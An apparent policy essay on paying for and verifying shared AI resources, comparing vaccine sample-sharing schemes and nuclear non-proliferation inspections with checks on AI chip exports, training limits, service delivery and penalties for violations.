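*Beyond frictionless access* (Shao, November 2026) proposes keeping a link to the samples but making companies' duties begin later. Each sample and sequence would carry a persistent identifier, a label that stays with it as it passes between databases, contractors and AI systems. A university scientist studying the virus would have no duties. If the university began developing a product with a company, the partners would have to give notice. Full duties would begin when the project reached a listed event, such as preclinical testing of a product, a related patent filing, an exclusive licence, an application to a regulator or a sale.

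An auditor would only have to prove that someone had materially used a sequence in a vaccine project, not that the sequence caused the vaccine to exist. For an AI model, the auditor would have to find the labelled sequence in the training data for work directed at a product. This is much easier than answering the question Love considers unanswerable. But the auditor would depend on the company's own records, and a company that wanted to avoid paying could train on an unlabelled copy. Shao also accepts that the system would remain vulnerable if major manufacturers stayed outside it, and wants governments to test it in simulated outbreaks before relying on it.

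Sales are a better basis than labels for deciding who owes money, though labels can help decide who receives it. Shao would pool the money and suggests, as a starting point for testing, a score that gives 40% weight to current health needs, 25% to structural vulnerability, 20% to documented contributions of samples and data, and 15% to gaps in laboratories, regulation or manufacturing. If the duty to pay came from sales, Uganda could lose at most a fifth of its possible score when a label was lost, whereas a duty that depended on the label could disappear with it, releasing the company from the whole debt.

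### Sales and services in AI

A charge on sales removes the need to trace each gain from AI to its source, as it does for genetic sequences. If a drug company discovered a malaria medicine using three AI models, each trained partly on African health records, tracing the gain would mean dividing the credit among the models and then among their data. Governments could also license the sale of hosted AI and renew a licence only if the developer had a certificate showing that it had paid what it owed and delivered what it promised.

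Rules triggered by sales of model access work poorly when a developer keeps its best model for its own use. It might use the model to design medicines or trade shares. A charge on total revenue would cover income from selling the medicines, but trading gains would need a separate rule. Developers that give away open weights may have few sales to tax, and requiring a licence to sell would not stop people from downloading a dangerous model.

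Tracing is still useful for investigating leaks. A supplier that gave a model to five licensed operators could mark each copy slightly differently. If a stolen copy appeared online, the mark would show investigators which operator to investigate first, though a careful thief might remove it.

Checking that an AI service has arrived is also harder than counting vaccine doses at an airport. A provider could send a clinic's questions to a smaller model at busy times without saying so. Inspectors could open ordinary-looking accounts, ask the same test questions every week, and compare the scores and waiting times with those of paying customers. If paying customers waited two seconds and sponsored clinics waited forty, the provider would have broken a promise of equal service. Shao's proposed public registry, listing each company's commitments beside its deliveries, would also suit AI.

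### The nuclear exchange and its inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have the technology agree to help. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate on disarmament. Each country without weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use.

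A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check its records against the material by weighing items and taking samples, and they use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. They can do this because a bomb needs a physical quantity of material. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the IAEA watches for 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium.

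Checking declared material is less useful against a government that builds a secret plant. The IAEA therefore created the Additional Protocol, which considerably expands its inspection rights but is voluntary. According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, a defence of the treaty, 143 treaty members had signed the protocol and 122 had brought it into force by about 2014.

Supplier countries can add their own conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), American law requires a framework agreement before significant civilian nuclear exports. The recipient must get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the transferred material, since those steps can produce material for a bomb. Some experts want recipients to give up both activities, but the law does not require this.

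The American security think tank CNAS (2026) judges that the United States and others have been "relatively successful" at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, though it sees new reasons to doubt that this will last. Inspections were only part of the reason for this success, since American promises to defend allies also reduced the demand for weapons.

### Whether peaceful help led to weapons programmes

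*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

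Fuhrmann's *Iran's Nuclear Program* gives examples of countries obtaining plutonium from reactors that others had supplied. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor when the two were allies. Between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly practised extracting plutonium from material irradiated in that reactor. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes.

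In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, which runs a technical cooperation programme for its members. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding uranium or designing reactors, from projects in medicine, farming and other fields. Using data for each year from 1972 to 2000, they tested whether countries with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme. They also took account of military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals, economic capacity and each country's other nuclear projects.

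The average country had 0.7 fuel-cycle projects under way. Raising that to 4.1, two standard deviations above the average, increased the predicted chance of a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. The risk was more than five times as high, but the increase was only about six countries in a thousand a year. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same change raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

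Neither study could assign help at random, so countries that already wanted weapons may have asked for more help. Brown and Kaplow tested this by looking at projects three years before a weapons programme began. The link between help and weapons programmes was weaker but still present, which suggests that some of the help encouraged countries to start one. The three-year link disappeared for countries continuing an existing programme, so those countries may have been seeking out useful projects.

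Their results also complicate Fuhrmann's, because once they included IAEA projects, agreements between pairs of countries no longer had a statistically significant effect. They point out that Fuhrmann's running total of agreements assumes their benefits never fade. But their own data start in 1972, leaving out the early nuclear age, and they did not test Fuhrmann's claim that help matters more when a country is under threat.

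Miller (2017) makes the main counter-argument in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller agrees that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign purchases, reactors and inspectors give intelligence agencies more to watch, and sanctions do more damage because a country with reactors usually depends on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor.

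Miller counted 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to acquire them once they had sought them. Hymans goes further in *Security Studies*, using Yugoslavia as the main case to argue that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build a bomb.

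Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so both may be right. Miller counts only countries that were building or running power reactors, while Fuhrmann's data include research reactors and training. A power station may attract enough scrutiny to offset the technical help it provides, while a scientist's training attracts much less. The evidence therefore does not support refusing all peaceful help, but it is a good reason to be careful with skills and equipment close to weapons work. In AI, the equivalents of these are training methods and large amounts of computing power, rather than a program for reading X-rays.

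The IAEA's experience is also a warning about who should approve projects. A retired safeguards official told Brown and Kaplow that colleagues reviewing a batch of projects "were stunned" when the official marked several as risky, because nobody had done so before. The American government flagged 1,565 projects for possible risk between 1998 and 2006, but had more than a title for only 3% of them. An AI agreement should give the decision to someone who doesn't have to meet a target for the number of projects, and that person should see the technical details before deciding.

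### What inspectors could check for AI

Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors would do better to check chips, the size of training runs and the identity of users. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate methods that American officials, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. The table uses their ratings except for meters and proofs of training, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places at the research stage.

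| Recipient's duty | Check | Readiness and effectiveness in 2026 | What the supplier or inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the agreed site | Visit and compare serial numbers | Established; high | The building's layout and equipment |
| Keep chips at the agreed site | Time the chips' replies to a trusted computer | New; high | Roughly where the chips are |
| Stay below a limit on training | Audit how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer | New; medium | Who uses how much, and when |
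| Stay below a limit on training | Read meters in the chips, or check a mathematical proof of what they trained | Still in research | Perhaps only the size and type of the run |
| Admit only approved users | Check identities and company ownership | Established; medium | Names, owners and business links |
| Keep to the declared purpose | Compare it with the customer's line of business | Fairly established; low | What the customer does |

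Timing a chip's reply to a message can help check its location because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Nairobi sends a message and receives a reply that only that chip could produce within five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of Nairobi. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method is little use while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, so someone still has to check deliveries.

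Even inspectors who visit a site can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced the missing hardware with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their hosts' credentials, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work.

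Limits on training are easier to check when the recipient has few chips, because a large training run takes longer. A run of 10²⁵ operations that takes 10,000 advanced chips a month would take 1,000 chips more than nine months. An inspector who read the usage records every three months would have several chances to notice it. The inspector would still miss someone who downloaded a powerful open model and removed its safeguards, because that takes far less computing power.

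The hardest task is finding chips that nobody has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect checks on known data centres and newly made chips to keep working even as dangerous training needs less computing power. As a last resort, the authorities can cut a known building's electricity. Searches for hidden sites would fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose data they cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

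Hidden chips also weaken the checks on declared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could run forbidden experiments on a secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on monitored chips. The run would look permissible to inspectors. Iraq hid its nuclear work in a similar way. In 1983 American intelligence found no identifiable weapons programme there, partly, Miller argues, because analysts expected Iraq to begin with a power reactor.

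Recipients have their own reasons to worry about inspection. A list of approved users could give a foreign government the names of a ministry's security staff, and inspectors in a hospital's data centre might see patient records. An agreement should require the least revealing check that works, such as daily timed replies, with visits only when something looks wrong. The same inspectors should also visit suppliers to confirm that they have set aside the promised capacity and follow the same training limits. Governments that distrust one another could develop verification tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) concludes that research on verification may be suitable for such cooperation.

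### Penalties that reach the right people

Detecting a violation is of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond. Roberts argues that the IAEA can't be relied on to react quickly enough when a country diverts nuclear material, and that governments have no consensus on how to treat violators. An AI agreement should set out the response to violations in advance.

Suppose a government receives 2,000 chips for hospitals and universities, and inspectors can't find 200 of them.

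1. The inspectors ask for an explanation within 30 days. Some of the chips may have failed, in which case the operator can produce the broken parts.
2. If the chips are still missing, the inspectors publish their finding and visit more often at the government's expense.
3. If the evidence points to the army, suppliers stop sending new chips and parts, and an outside operator takes over the remaining 1,800.
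4. If the government refuses to cooperate, suppliers end all transfers of computing power and close the accounts of everyone involved.

If inspectors found that someone was using the chips to train a model for weapons work, suppliers should go straight to the last step. Even then, they should leave the clinics' hosted access in place unless the clinics were involved. Cutting it off would do little to the minister who diverted the chips, but patients whose nurses rely on the medical chatbot may have no other source of advice. A regional organisation could keep the service running without giving the government any control over it.

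Cutting off every benefit can also leave the supplier with no influence, because the recipient then has little reason to let inspectors stay. In late 2002, the United States and its partners accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and stopped shipments of fuel oil. North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors.

Miller's argument about sanctions implies that the threat of losing supplies deters misuse because the recipient depends on them. A second supplier or a stockpile reduces that dependence, which protects an honest recipient from being cut off unfairly but also protects a dishonest one from being punished. Suppliers could ease this conflict by agreeing not to replace chips withheld after an independent panel confirms a violation. They could still replace chips that a supplier withheld for its own reasons.

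Penalties for suppliers need similar care, because banning a developer's model outright would harm the hospitals that already use it. A developer that fails to deliver could first be required to make up the missing service, then lose money from a deposit, then lose the right to sign new customers. Shao's list of remedies for vaccine makers also begins with plans to correct the failure and the recovery of unpaid sums, and its harshest remedy is restricting future contracts with WHO.

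### Signs that an agreement is failing

- Official reports count contracts and accounts, but nobody publishes how many people received a useful service.
- Sponsored users wait longer than paying customers, or get an older model than the contract names.
- The largest developers or markets are still outside the agreement after several years.
- Inspectors visit only the sites that the host suggests, on dates the host has chosen.
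- The number of unaccounted-for chips keeps rising, even though each loss has a plausible explanation.
- Inspectors have never reported a violation, and can't say how many sites they have checked.
- The office that promotes projects also decides whether they are safe.
- Suppliers punish violations by cutting off clinics, while the officials responsible keep their chips.
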